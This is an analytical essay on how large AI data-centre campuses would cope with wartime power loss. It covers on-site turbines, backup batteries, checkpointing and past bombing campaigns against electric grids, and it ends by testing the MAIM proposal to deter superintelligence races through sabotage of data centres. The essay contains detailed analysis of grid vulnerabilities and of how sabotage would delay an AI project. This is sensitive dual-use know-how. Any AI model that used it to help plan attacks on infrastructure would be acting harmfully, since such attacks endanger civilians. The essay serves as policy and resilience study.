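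Epoch expects about 80 percent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the true figure behind its estimate of 946 megawatts is probably between about 680 and 1,320. IT power excludes cooling and other overheads, which add 20 to 50 percent, so Abilene would draw roughly 1,000 to 1,250 megawatts at full load. However, Epoch finds that data centres typically average only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity.

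Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the company installed natural gas turbines to power the site quickly, along with a large battery facility. Workers began clearing land in February 2025. The first large group of computers was running by October, with about 240 megawatts of IT power, and the site had reached 946 megawatts by June 2026.

The Abilene campus uses both grid power and its own gas plant, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). The developer, Crusoe, says in a statement quoted by the data vendor Cleanview that the campus connects directly to the Texas grid and draws mainly on the region's renewable energy. Cleanview also found permit documents listing 360 megawatts of on-site gas turbines.

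The Chinese sites that Epoch AI has measured are much smaller. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts of IT power and may reach 351 by early 2028, according to Epoch's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Its chips provide about 7 percent of the computing capacity that Epoch attributed to Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. The campus has backup generators.

China's latest energy plan calls for connecting data centres to green energy. Beijing apparently wants them to use up surplus wind and solar power, according to Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026). The energy company Envision has opened the first 120 megawatts of a planned two-gigawatt campus at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia and says that renewable energy powers it directly, according to Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* (2026).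 But in Yicai Global's *Envision Turns Wind Power Into AI Power in Northern China*, an Envision representative says the company "plans to develop" direct supply, so it's unclear how much of the campus's power bypasses the public grid today.

A campus fed by wind needs storage or another source for calm days. Ulanqab's energy storage can hold 11.1 gigawatt-hours, which would run a one-gigawatt campus for about eleven hours if the rest of the city used none of it.

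### Why owners build their own power stations

In many places a new grid connection takes five to ten years, according to the IEA report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026). SpaceXAI went from bare ground to 946 megawatts in sixteen months, and a developer working at that speed cannot wait for a new connection.

Texas is an example of how long the queues for grid connections have become. In December 2024, data centres and other large users had asked the state's grid operator, ERCOT, for 63 gigawatts of connections. By August 2026, requests had reached 474 gigawatts, according to *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026). The highest demand ever recorded in the state is a little over 90 gigawatts.

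Much of what is in the queue will never be built. In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 gigawatts, from its first group study of large users. Thomas Gleeson, the chairman of the state's utility commission, had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". But speculative requests delay real ones, because engineers have to study how each new user would affect the network.

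On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). ERCOT paused its group study the same day and stopped allowing data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to switch on. In September Abbott also halted environmental permits, which would have covered on-site power plants too, since gas turbines need air pollution permits.

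The environmental agency was issuing permits again by 16 November. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that the pause on grid connections had ended, and ERCOT's audit reports were due on 10 December. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in the November election and takes office in January, has promised an immediate moratorium on data centres, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports that Abbott wanted legislators to encourage data centres to bring their own generating capacity. The delays and the politics both push developers to generate power on site.

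On-site gas power can cost much more than grid power. Spencer and Singh estimate that it costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour if each turbine is available 85 percent of the time. Large industrial users in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. Most data centre owners still prefer the grid, and some plan to keep their turbines as backup once they have a grid connection.

An owner who buys turbines to get around the queue for a grid connection therefore also gets a campus that can run through some blackouts, although nobody designed it for war. It is uncertain how common such campuses will become. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), a slide presentation, puts planned on-site gas projects for American data centres at 47 gigawatts. Satellite images suggest that construction has started on about a fifth of the projects. Spencer and Singh expect on-site power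 to cover only 6 to 13 percent of the growth in American data centre capacity to 2030, so most new sites would still depend on the grid.

### Spare turbines and a shared fuel supply

A campus that relies on its own turbines needs spare capacity, because some turbines will always be under repair. Spencer and Singh put the spare capacity at 30 to 70 percent of demand, so a one-gigawatt campus needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines.

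Suppose the campus needs twenty 50-megawatt turbines, each of which works 95 percent of the time, and that they fail independently. All twenty would be working only 36 percent of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times). If the owner buys 26, at least twenty will be working for all but about two hours a year. With 200-megawatt turbines the campus needs five, and the owner has to buy eight to limit the shortfall to about three hours a year. Smaller turbines need less spare capacity because each failure removes less power.

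The calculation assumes that the turbines fail independently, but turbines that share one gas supply can all stop at once if that supply fails, no matter how many spares there are. Spencer and Singh suggest turbines that can also burn liquid fuel stored on site, or separate diesel generators. A gigawatt of gas-fired power at 40 percent efficiency burns about 6 million cubic metres of gas a day, so the owner also has to compete with other users for gas, as Iran's power stations did in November 2026.

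Diesel generators supplying a gigawatt would use about 6 million litres of fuel a day, enough to fill roughly 200 road tankers. A site can store enough for a day or two, but after that it needs steady deliveries.

### From the first second to the first week

When grid supply fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over within a fraction of a second. This is a bank of batteries with electronics that hold the voltage steady, and it usually lasts a few minutes. Diesel generators normally start within a minute. The aircraft-derived gas turbines that developers favour for speed take about five minutes to reach full output.

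| Time since the grid failed | What supplies the campus | What the computers can do |
|---|---|---|
| First seconds | UPS batteries | Keep running |
| Minutes | Batteries, while generators start | Keep running, or save their work and shut down |
| Hours | Generators or on-site turbines | Run as much as the generators can carry |
| Days | The same, if fuel keeps arriving | Run whatever the owner thinks worth the fuel |

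AI sites need batteries even when nothing has failed. Thousands of chips in a training run work in step, so they start and stop drawing power together. Spencer and Singh cite a block of AI computers whose demand jumped from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second, far too fast for any turbine to follow, so batteries cover the gap. Spencer and Singh expect data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of longer-lasting battery storage by 2030, up from about 5 in 2025. Owners buy most of it to smooth demand and help the grid, but the same batteries can carry some of the load while generators start.

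An ordinary cloud hall usually has enough generators for everything inside it, plus spares, because banks, shops and hospitals depend on it. Many AI halls have less backup. A training run can stop and resume later, so the owner may decide that losing a few hours of work a year costs less than backing up the whole hall. Covering a gigawatt would take about 400 large diesel generators of 2.5 megawatts each, most of which would stand idle all year. Some designs provide generators only for the cooling, storage and network equipment, and let the chips shut down in an orderly way.

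This saving makes less sense for halls that answer users' requests, which are as sensitive to interruptions as any cloud service. Owners can use the same chips for both jobs, and Epoch notes that a large site may run many kinds of work at once. As AI companies earn more from running models, they may want more backup than they have now.

### Northern Virginia, 10 July 2024

Northern Virginia has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects lines against surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line there. The voltage in the area dipped six times, each for less than a tenth of a second. About 60 data centres dropped off the grid together, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*. They had been drawing about 1,500 megawatts.

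The data centres' own protective equipment, not a utility, had switched them to backup power, and the loss of demand surprised the grid's operators, according to *Incident Review* by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids. Power stations were suddenly producing 1,500 megawatts that nobody was using, so frequency rose. The trade publication Power Magazine reports that it peaked at 60.047 hertz and took four minutes to settle, while voltage climbed to 7 percent above normal. Operators quickly cut the stations' output and switched off equipment that was holding voltage up.

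Frequency rose only slightly because the eastern North American grid is one of the largest in the world. In the earlier example of a grid with 100 gigawatt-seconds of stored rotational energy, losing the same load would raise frequency by nearly 0.4 hertz per second. On a small national grid, a campus of this size could cause a wider failure by disconnecting to protect its equipment.

About 1,260 of the 1,500 megawatts of demand did not return to the grid for hours, although the grid had cleared the fault in an instant and could have supplied them almost at once. Backup systems often treat repeated dips as a sign that the supply is failing and stay on generators until staff switch them back. Computers on backup power could keep working in the meantime.

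The event is good evidence that data centres can move to backup together on this scale, but weaker evidence about a single campus. The 60 sites averaged about 25 megawatts each, and most were probably ordinary cloud halls with generators for their full load. A training hall without such generators would have run on batteries for a few minutes and then shut down, unless someone had reconnected it to the grid first.

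Similar events since then have been larger. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* reports a loss of about 1,800 megawatts in February 2025. Wharton's *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026) reports that about 3,800 megawatts moved to backup on 22 July 2026 after another line fault in the same area, the largest transfer that PJM, the regional grid operator, has experienced. PJM reports that the first 2,970 megawatts dropped off at once.

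In a grid under attack, brief dips would come much more often than in Virginia. A campus that disconnected at each one could burn its fuel reserves while the grid could still supply it, and could make the grid harder to operate. The grid operator might therefore require the campus to ride through dips as a condition of staying connected.

### Checkpoints and what an interruption loses

Training a large model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over weeks or months. The chips' memory holds the current values but loses them when the power fails, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy from which training can resume. For a model with a trillion parameters, the parameters and the optimiser's running averages might take up 12 terabytes (12 bytes per parameter). A storage system that writes a terabyte per second would save that in 12 seconds.

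If a run saves a checkpoint every *T* minutes and then stops without warning, it loses *T*/2 minutes of work on average. Saving more often loses less but spends more time on saving. If each save holds up training for *d* minutes and interruptions come every *M* minutes on average, the interval that wastes least is approximately

T = √(2dM)

If a save takes ten seconds and interruptions come every three hours, the best interval between saves is about eight minutes, and a sudden stop loses about four minutes of computation on average.

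While training its Llama 3 model in 2024, Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days on a run using some 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. Hardware faults caused most of them. Meta's engineers reported that more than 90 percent of the time still went on useful training, so the interruptions took less than 130 hours in total, or under 17 minutes each on average, including restarts.

A power failure could cause a longer delay, because most of Meta's interruptions involved a few faulty machines while the rest of the cluster stayed powered and ready to continue. After a blackout, staff would have to restore cooling, storage and networks before the chips, switch the chips on in groups so that the power supply could keep up, and replace whatever had failed in the process. Companies have published little about how long this takes at a large campus. A few hours seems plausible after a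 clean shutdown, and longer after a sudden one, since equipment tends to fail when it cools and reheats.

If interruptions also rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 300,000 chips as reliable as Meta's would stop about every nine minutes. Training at that scale requires software that keeps the run going when a machine fails, and the same software should also help engineers recover from a partial loss of power.

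With a few minutes of battery power, a campus can save a final checkpoint and lose almost no completed work. Training can resume from that checkpoint when power returns, provided the storage survives. A twelve-hour power cut with a three-hour restart delays the run by about fifteen hours, and ten such cuts would delay it by more than six days. Ukraine's steelworks could not stop as easily, because a blast furnace needs careful handling to avoid damage when it goes cold. This advantage disappears if the data centre itself is hit, as Amazon's customers in the Gulf found when they had no copies of their data elsewhere.

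### Running on part of the power

A campus can keep running on less power, for example by slowing its chips down. The power a chip uses for switching rises in proportion to its speed and to the square of its voltage, and a slower chip can run at a lower voltage. In the ideal case, reducing speed and voltage by 10 percent each cuts that power by 27 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.73). The real saving is smaller, because memory, networks and idle circuits still need electricity. Even so, the first cuts in power reduce computing by a much smaller percentage.

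The other way is to switch off whole halls. A training run that was using all the chips has to restart from its checkpoint on fewer of them and will take correspondingly longer. An owner with several runs in progress could pause the less important ones and give their power to the rest.

Even in peacetime, some developers are designing AI data centres to use less power when the grid is strained. S&P Global (2025) described one such project by the data centre company Digital Realty and the start-up Emerald AI. The main attraction is a faster connection, because a grid operator can accept a new customer sooner if the customer agrees to use less at peak times. A campus with software that handles planned cuts would also be better prepared for rationing.

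A campus needs less on-site generation if it can run at reduced power. Spencer and Singh cite a study by the Electric Power Research Institute in which large data centres used an average of 75 percent of their grid-connected capacity over a year. A campus with a one-gigawatt connection and a similar load would use 750 megawatts on average, so 500 megawatts of its own generation would cover two-thirds of that. Slowing the chips and pausing some work would close the remaining gap.

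### How long replacements take in 2026

If an attack destroys equipment, the campus may have to wait for replacements in the same queues that led its owner to build turbines.

| What a site may need | Typical wait | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Two to three years on average | Spencer and Singh |
| Gas turbine | About five years | Spencer and Singh |
| Grid connection | Five to ten years in many places | Spencer and Singh |
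| New transmission line | Four to eight years in advanced economies | IEA, 2025 |

The IEA wrote in 2025 that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. The wait for turbines also looks unlikely to shrink soon. American buyers ordered about 54 gigawatts of turbines in 2025, a little over 40 percent of the world total, which puts global orders at around 130 gigawatts. Manufacturers can build 50 to 60 gigawatts a year, so those orders amount to more than two years of output. Only about a tenth of the American orders were clearly meant to power data centres directly.

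These waits apply to a customer who orders today and takes a normal place in the queue. A government that treated a campus as urgent could pay for an earlier place, take equipment meant for another project, or move a transformer from a less important substation. Donors did something similar when they sent Ukraine used transformers, but spare equipment was less scarce then, and many other buyers are now ahead in the queue.

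The excess capacity that on-site generation requires would also help here. A campus that has bought 26 turbines to run 20 can lose six and still meet its full load, provided the others have fuel. If the machines are of the same type, it can also strip a wrecked one for parts, as Iraqi engineers did in 1991. A grid-connected campus with no turbines has no such spares on site and depends on the utility's.

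## What made outages short or long

In May 1999 Serbian crews restarted most of a blacked-out grid within a day. Eight years earlier, the Iraqi governorate of Erbil waited 89 days for electricity. Griffith's *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (1994), the thesis he condensed into his article, compares such campaigns. Its six cases are the theories of American air planners before the Second World War, Germany, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. For each, Griffith recorded how much of the power system the bombers destroyed, what the planners had hoped for and what happened. He did not tabulate how long users went without power, because he was asking whether blackouts helped to win wars.

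### Four reasons for bombing a grid

The idea of attacking electric grids dates from the 1930s, when instructors at the US Army's Air Corps Tactical School studied New York City's power supply. They argued that losing it would stop transport, disrupt the water supply and make life so hard that people would rather accept the enemy's terms. Griffith found that planners in later wars gave four reasons for such attacks, often several at once.

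Some planners hoped to break civilian morale. Studies after the Second World War found that bombing depressed people roughly in proportion to what they had to go without, but seldom led them to oppose their governments. Other planners wanted to raise the cost of war for enemy leaders. Griffith thought that leaders who had staked their position on a war would not end it because of power cuts, and they had their own generators. In Iraq, planners also aimed to hamper the armed forces directly. But armies use little electricity, about 1 percent of the national total in the United States, so a government can keep supplying its forces even when very little is left.

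Griffith considered the remaining aim, slowing war production, the only sound one. Arms factories use a lot of power, and many of their processes cannot run without it. But he expected results only in a long war against a country that had a few large, poorly connected power stations and could not replace lost production from stockpiles or imports.

Griffith had less direct evidence for this exception than for rejecting the other three aims. It came mainly from Germany, whose power stations the Allies never attacked systematically. After the war, power specialists on the US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that the stations would have been an excellent target. In November 1943, Germany was already cutting the power it supplied by 8 percent. Output of synthetic nitrogen had fallen by 12.5 percent and output of steel by 20 percent. But the Survey's economists thought the Germans had probably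 overestimated how vulnerable their grid was, and Griffith found no proof that these shortages had reduced the output of weapons.

### North Korea, 1952

By June 1952 the front in the Korean War had barely moved for a year and peace talks had stalled, so American commanders wanted to put pressure on North Korea and its allies from the air. From 23 June, aircraft under United Nations command attacked the hydroelectric stations that produced most of North Korea's electricity, and in four days they put 11 of 13 generating facilities out of action. *The Yalu Bombings* (1952), a CIA memo, estimated that the attacks eliminated about 90 percent of the country's power, and reported that only one minor hydroelectric plant and several small thermal plants remained.

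The blackout in North Korea's capital seems to have lasted closer to four weeks than the two Griffith gives, though two may be right for some places. The Polish Embassy's *Report from the Embassy of the People's Republic of Poland* (1952) says that power returned around 20 July, four weeks after the first raid. The government supplied industry first, then the waterworks, people who worked underground and the embassies. In early August supply was still limited and kept failing. In a message of 30 June, which the CIA (1952) reported, the North Korean military expected "no power until 20 July".

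Suiho, on the Chinese border, was the largest of the stations. In August the CIA (1952) thought it might be back at its old output by the 23rd, two months after the raids. The bombs had mainly damaged transformers and other surface equipment and had not touched the generators deep inside the dam. The Changjin plant in the east fared worse. The war wrecked most of its installations, according to the CIA's *The Changjin-gang Hydroelectric Power Plant*.

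The blackout stopped many workshops, irrigation pumps and rice mills. It also left Manchuria, in north-east China, 23 percent short of the electricity it needed in 1952, and 30 of its 51 most important industries missed their targets for the year. But North Korea staggered factory shifts, bought small generators and kept receiving weapons from the Soviet Union and China. The armistice came thirteen months after the raids.

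### North Vietnam, 1967 to 1972

The United States bombed North Vietnam's power stations occasionally from 1965 and systematically from the spring of 1967. By the end of May it had destroyed 85 percent of the country's generating capacity and badly damaged the transmission network. The North Vietnamese government supplied priority users from about 2,000 portable generators and five underground diesel stations. It asked residents of Hanoi to use less electricity and foreign embassies to switch off their air conditioning. Factories went back to hand tools. By 1968, Soviet and Chinese aid had reached $600 million in economic support and $1 billion in military support. A CIA report cited by Griffith concluded that the bombing had hurt industry without reducing the country's ability to continue the war.

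Griffith gives no figure for how long households waited for power. In May 1967, President Lyndon Johnson's former adviser McGeorge Bundy wrote to him, "The lights have not stayed off in Haiphong". American aircraft had struck the port's power plants on 20 April, so some electricity must have returned within six weeks.

Bombing of power stations resumed in 1972 and eventually eliminated almost 90 percent of North Vietnam's generating capacity. One plant in Hanoi was out for six months. North Vietnam signed a peace agreement in January 1973, but Griffith could not establish how much the loss of power had contributed.

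### The campaigns side by side

An asterisk in the table marks a weak figure, based on an interested party's claim, scattered reports or a rough inference. "Some power" means electricity for at least part of the day.

| Campaign | Main damage | Worst loss | When most users had some power | When capacity recovered | Repeated attacks | Who kept power or got it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1952 | Hydroelectric stations and their transformers | About 90% of supply* | After 2 to 4 weeks* | Largest station after 2 months*; others unknown | Over four days | Industry, then waterworks and embassies |
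| North Vietnam, 1967 | Power stations and network | 85% of capacity | Haiphong within 6 weeks*; elsewhere unknown | Unknown | Until 1968, and again in 1972 | Government, key industry, embassies |
| Iraq, 1991 | Power stations and their switchyards | 88 to 97% of capacity | By May, after up to 4 months* | Two-thirds of peak demand 6 months after the ceasefire | For 43 days | Intelligence services |
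| Serbia, early May 1999 | Short circuits, little destroyed | 70% of the country | Within about a day* | No lasting loss | At least twice | Leaders in bunkers* |
| Serbia, late May 1999 | Transformers, network and some power plants | 70 to 80% of the country | After days, in Belgrade perhaps weeks* | Largely by October*; full repair took over 8 years | Several times | Hospitals and bakeries |
| Ukraine, 2022–23 | Substations | Nearly the whole grid, on 23 November | Within a day or two of the collapse* | Shortage over after 4 months | At least 13 waves | Households before steelworks |
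| Ukraine, 2024–26 | Power stations, later the network too | About three-quarters of capacity, including occupied stations | Often within a day, then rationing | Not yet | Throughout | Listed priority users; firms that imported power |
| Iran, spring 2026 | Network and some power stations | About 7% of capacity* | Mostly within an hour* | Over a third of the damage repaired after 2 months* | For over five weeks, and again in July | No general blackout |

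The "worst loss" column mixes shares of generating capacity with shares of a country in darkness, so its percentages can't be ranked. The two columns on recovery are easier to compare. In every case with serious damage and usable figures, most users had some power long before crews finished repairs. Most users who kept their supply were small. A bakery or an intelligence headquarters needs very little electricity, whereas a gigawatt campus would need a noticeable share of a damaged country's supply.

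Eight campaigns are too few to reliably separate five explanations, especially when several factors changed at once. In late May 1999, for example, NATO switched to more destructive weapons and struck on successive nights. The type of damage and the amount of spare capacity best fit the outages in the table. Dispersal has been tested least convincingly.

### What the attacks damaged

The link between equipment damage and outage length is clearest in Serbia, where outages lasted hours when the equipment survived and days or longer when it did not. Suiho's recovery fits this pattern, since its generators were intact. In Ukraine, crews fully restored more than two-thirds of the damaged substations within six months of the first strikes in October 2022. Ten months after Russia began a new round of attacks in October 2025, crews had repaired only about half of the damaged generating capacity.

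A Modern War Institute essay (2026) estimates that a damaged substation takes days to repair and a destroyed turbine hall takes years. But crews could often restore a substation quickly only because its large transformers had survived, and a bombed power station did not always take years to repair. At Beiji, Iraq's largest power station, all six generating units were running again five months after bombs damaged them.

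The type of damage is a poorer guide to how long users wait for power to return. After the December 2025 raid on Kyiv, crews reconnected most customers within a day, but the power stations still needed months of work and electricity remained scarce.

### Spare capacity

The amount of generating capacity a country had to spare on the day of an attack helps explain how long its outages lasted. Iraq and Ukraine both had far more capacity than they needed before the attacks, and both restored a usable supply while much of it was still broken. Iran had been short of electricity for years, but mainly in summer. Its outages were brief in the spring of 2026, but residents reported power cuts lasting hours when the bombing resumed in July.

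War also reduces demand. Ukrainians used a third less electricity in early 2023 than two years before. Griffith notes that most German industries ran a single shift throughout the Second World War, so factories could have lowered peak demand by spreading the same work over more hours.

Iraq's surplus generating capacity did not prevent its initial blackout. Outsiders can also misjudge how much spare capacity a country has. The Strategic Bombing Survey found that Germany's grid had been close to collapse during the Second World War, although Allied analysts had thought it had a comfortable reserve.

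### Dispersal and interconnection

Griffith expected a grid to withstand attacks better if it had many small stations and enough lines to move power between them. He wrote that China's 100 largest power stations accounted for only a quarter of its capacity, though China's grid is much larger now than in 1994. North Korea fits his view, since six hydroelectric plants had produced 90 percent of its electricity and it lost nearly all of that in four days. Iraq had 19 main stations and lost almost as much.

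Iran's grid is far more dispersed, and it survived, but it did not face a comparable attack. On 7 April, a day before the ceasefire, Plowright and Alonso (2026) wrote in *The consequences of bombing Iran's power stations* that strikes on energy had so far hit targets such as gas production and oil depots, and that taking power stations offline would be a major escalation. Iran later claimed that more than 7,000 megawatts of capacity had been heavily damaged, which is hard to reconcile with their account. They count roughly 90 power stations, while other sources give 130 to 150.

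Ukraine fits the argument for dispersal less well. Much of its capacity was in large stations, but its dense network let operators bring in power from elsewhere, and its grid has kept working. The network also spread the disturbance from the missile strikes of 23 November 2022, which shut down power stations that the missiles had not hit.

Factories can also generate their own power, as AI companies now do with turbines. Griffith points out that 42 percent of Germany's generating capacity was at industrial sites such as aluminium plants and the Krupp ironworks. Losing half of the public capacity would have reduced the country's total by a little over a quarter, and factories that generated enough for themselves might have lost no power.

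### Help from abroad

Soviet and Chinese technicians went to North Korea immediately after the raids of June 1952. Ukraine received transformers and other equipment from its allies, and in February 2026 it imported about a sixth of its electricity. The Modern War Institute essay attributes Ukraine's survival largely to these imports and donations and to the work of its repair crews. It warns that Taiwan, whose grid is much more isolated, could not rely on the same help.

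Foreign help was not necessary for a first recovery. Iraq and Serbia made their first recoveries despite sanctions, and Ukraine imported very little electricity in its first winter under attack. Outside help seems to matter more later, once crews have used up their spares and the machines they can strip for parts, as Iraq's engineers had by September 1991.

A country can also import the goods that its factories can no longer make. North Korea and North Vietnam relied on imports to keep fighting, so restoring electricity mattered less to their war efforts than it would have for a country without foreign supplies.

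### Repeated attacks

In North Vietnam, American aircraft kept returning to power stations until 1968 to undo repairs. Repeated raids also prolonged the blackouts in Iraq and Serbia. But they did not always keep the power off: Ukraine's national power shortage ended in early 2023 even though Russia was still hitting substations it had damaged before.

A pause in attacks does not guarantee a fast recovery either. By 5 March 2026 Ukrainian crews, working under attack, had partly restored 3.5 gigawatts of the capacity Russia had damaged that winter. Over the next six months or so, which included a lull in mass attacks, the total rose only to 4.8 gigawatts. The two counts may use different definitions of repair. Crews also probably fixed the least damaged units first, leaving those that needed new parts or extensive rebuilding.

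### Whether later wars bear Griffith out

The campaigns since 1994 mostly support Griffith's doubts that attacks on power grids weaken morale or put pressure on leaders. Ukraine has not accepted Russia's terms after more than four years of strikes on its energy system. Serbia is the possible exception, but Hills, a US Navy captain, doubted in *Counter Electrical Generation and Distribution* (2012) that the blackouts there had the desired effect, and agreed with Griffith that such attacks had generally been ineffective.

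*Why Trump's Power-Grid Bombing Plan Risks Catastrophe*, in the newsletter Escalation Trap, argues that bombing power systems has hardened societies and tightened their governments' control. This doesn't describe Serbia well, since Milosevic settled in June 1999 and lost office the following year.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* disagrees, arguing that an influential book by the political scientist Robert Pape, a critic of coercive bombing, may have misled policymakers about what strategic attack could achieve against an equally powerful enemy. Griffith's exception for war production also concerns wars between equally powerful enemies, and the table includes no such war. Power cuts reduced output at Ukraine's steelworks, but Ukraine receives weapons from abroad, so its experience cannot show whether attacking the grid could disarm a country that makes its own.

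Griffith's older cases may also understate what a blackout can do, because modern economies depend far more on electricity. Before the raids of December 1972, North Vietnam's power stations could produce only 115 megawatts, about a quarter of what the Kryvyi Rih steelworks uses at full load. Many Vietnamese were used to candles and oil lamps. Hills cites an American government forecast that the world would generate 84 percent more electricity in 2035 than in 2008, and says strategists remain interested in attacking power systems partly because dependence on electricity is growing.

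Ukraine is the best available test of this reply, because its cities depend on electricity for heat and water. The attacks on its grid caused severe hardship in freezing weather, but they did not make its government give in. Greater dependence on electricity therefore made the blackouts more harmful but no more effective as pressure. Dependence has a bigger effect on production, because a modern steelworks cannot switch to hand tools as Hanoi's factories did.

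Hills expected grids to become harder to black out by 2035, as more buildings generated and stored their own power. The Modern War Institute essay argues that older, centralised grids can no longer survive cheap, accurate weapons. Ukraine's grid was still running in December 2026, which counts against the stronger version of that claim. An isolated grid might fare worse.

Griffith also thought that planners who wanted to disable computers or communications would do better to work out how to attack those systems directly than to bomb the national grid that supplied them.

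## What an outage would cost an AI project

Griffith preferred direct attacks on computers to attacks on the grid, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang include both as options. Under their proposal, MAIM, the fear of sabotage would stop a state from racing to build superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task. They argue that a state with sole control of such a system might be able to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Either way, rivals would have reason to sabotage the project before it finished.

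The sabotage could range from covert interference with a training run to the destruction of data centres or the power plants that supply them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives several reasons to expect sabotage to work. The hardware costs billions of dollars and gives off so much heat that developers cannot easily put it underground. Most laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja do not estimate how long losing electricity would halt a project.

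### Objections and replies

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the research organisation RAND responded to the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr restates their objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also argues that neither could rely on its intelligence to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Each side would watch the other with growing suspicion, in what the three researchers called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

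Stopping a country's whole AI effort would require attacks on hundreds of sites. A state that only wanted to slow one project could attack far fewer, but it would gain less time.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, lists seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, and concludes that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a developer can add computing power in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. The attack might also fail, since the developer could rebuild its data centre or continue training at another site. The attacker would also have to fear retaliation. The paper cites the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

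Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which aim to prevent a weapon from existing. They also propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs develops the next generation of AI with no human involvement. They argue that vaguer lines can deter too, since nobody has brought down the American power grid by cyberattack even though the United States has never specified what would provoke a nuclear response.

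This reply is partly right, because a system of prevention does not need every feature of a system of retaliation. The power grid is weaker evidence, since nobody knows which states would have attacked it otherwise. The reply also mostly fails to address the doubt about effectiveness, because sabotage frightens a government only if it would set the project back by more than the government can tolerate.

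One criticism, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that states will find it harder to observe a rival's progress than the proposal assumes. It appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to the proposal, because mutual deterrence would slow both sides. But it warns that such deterrence depends on AI development needing very large data centres. Better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many sites could eventually remove that need.

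In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that MAIM delays AI development by six months or more. He takes China as the state that fears an American lead and multiplies three probabilities: a 70 percent chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power if the United States gets superintelligence first, a 60 percent chance that China acts if it expects this, and a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down if China acts.

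That estimate covers every kind of sabotage, from cyberattacks to nuclear explosions. Conventional strikes on data centres and the grid come fourth on his list of six, in order of severity. The chance that power cuts alone would cause a six-month delay must be lower, and a simple calculation suggests it is much lower.

### A campus with a quarter of the computing

Suppose a developer has a quarter of its computing on one gigawatt campus and the rest at sites on other grids. If the campus loses work in proportion to the power it lacks, the loss is

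campus-days lost = days of disruption × average share of power missing

Each campus does a quarter of the developer's work. If the developer can move work between sites perfectly, keeping urgent jobs running and postponing the rest, its project falls behind by a quarter of a day for each campus-day lost.

| Disruption | Campus-days lost | Project-days lost | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-day blackout | 1 | 0.25 | Serbia in early May 1999 |
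| Cuts of eight hours a day for 120 days | 40 | 10 | Ukrainian households in late 2022, at about ten hours a day |
| A quarter of normal power for 120 days | 90 | 22.5 | Iraq's national supply in May 1991 |
| Out of service for 180 days | 180 | 45 | Amazon's damaged Gulf sites, still not fully restored after nine months |

The outage in the last row would require damage to the campus itself or to equipment that takes a long time to replace, and it would still delay the project by only a month and a half. A six-month delay, which is Delaney's threshold, would require the campus to stay completely shut down for 720 days, or nearly two years.

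The delay is smaller still if the project is almost finished. If 90 days of work remain when the campus loses power, the other three-quarters of the computing capacity would finish it in 120 days, a delay of 30 days.

### Changing the assumptions

The example assumes that any work can move, which favours the developer. It also assumes that the campus has no generators and that the authorities treat it like any other customer, which disadvantage the developer. The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the project-days lost.

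| Disruption | Work cannot move | Campus can generate half its own power | Authorities protect its supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-day blackout | 1 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Cuts of eight hours a day for 120 days | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| A quarter of normal power for 120 days | 90 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Out of service for 180 days | 180 | 45 | 45 |

Delays quadruple if the whole project is waiting for one training run that no other site can host. The hard part of moving a run is finding enough idle chips, connected closely enough to work together on one run. Moving the files is easy, since a 12-terabyte checkpoint would cross a 100-gigabit-per-second link in 16 minutes. If another site could take the run at half speed, a six-month outage would delay it by 90 days and would also delay any work it displaced there.

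The quarter also depends on where the other sites are. If they all shared a grid with the campus, a general blackout would stop every site, and each day without power would delay the project by a full day.

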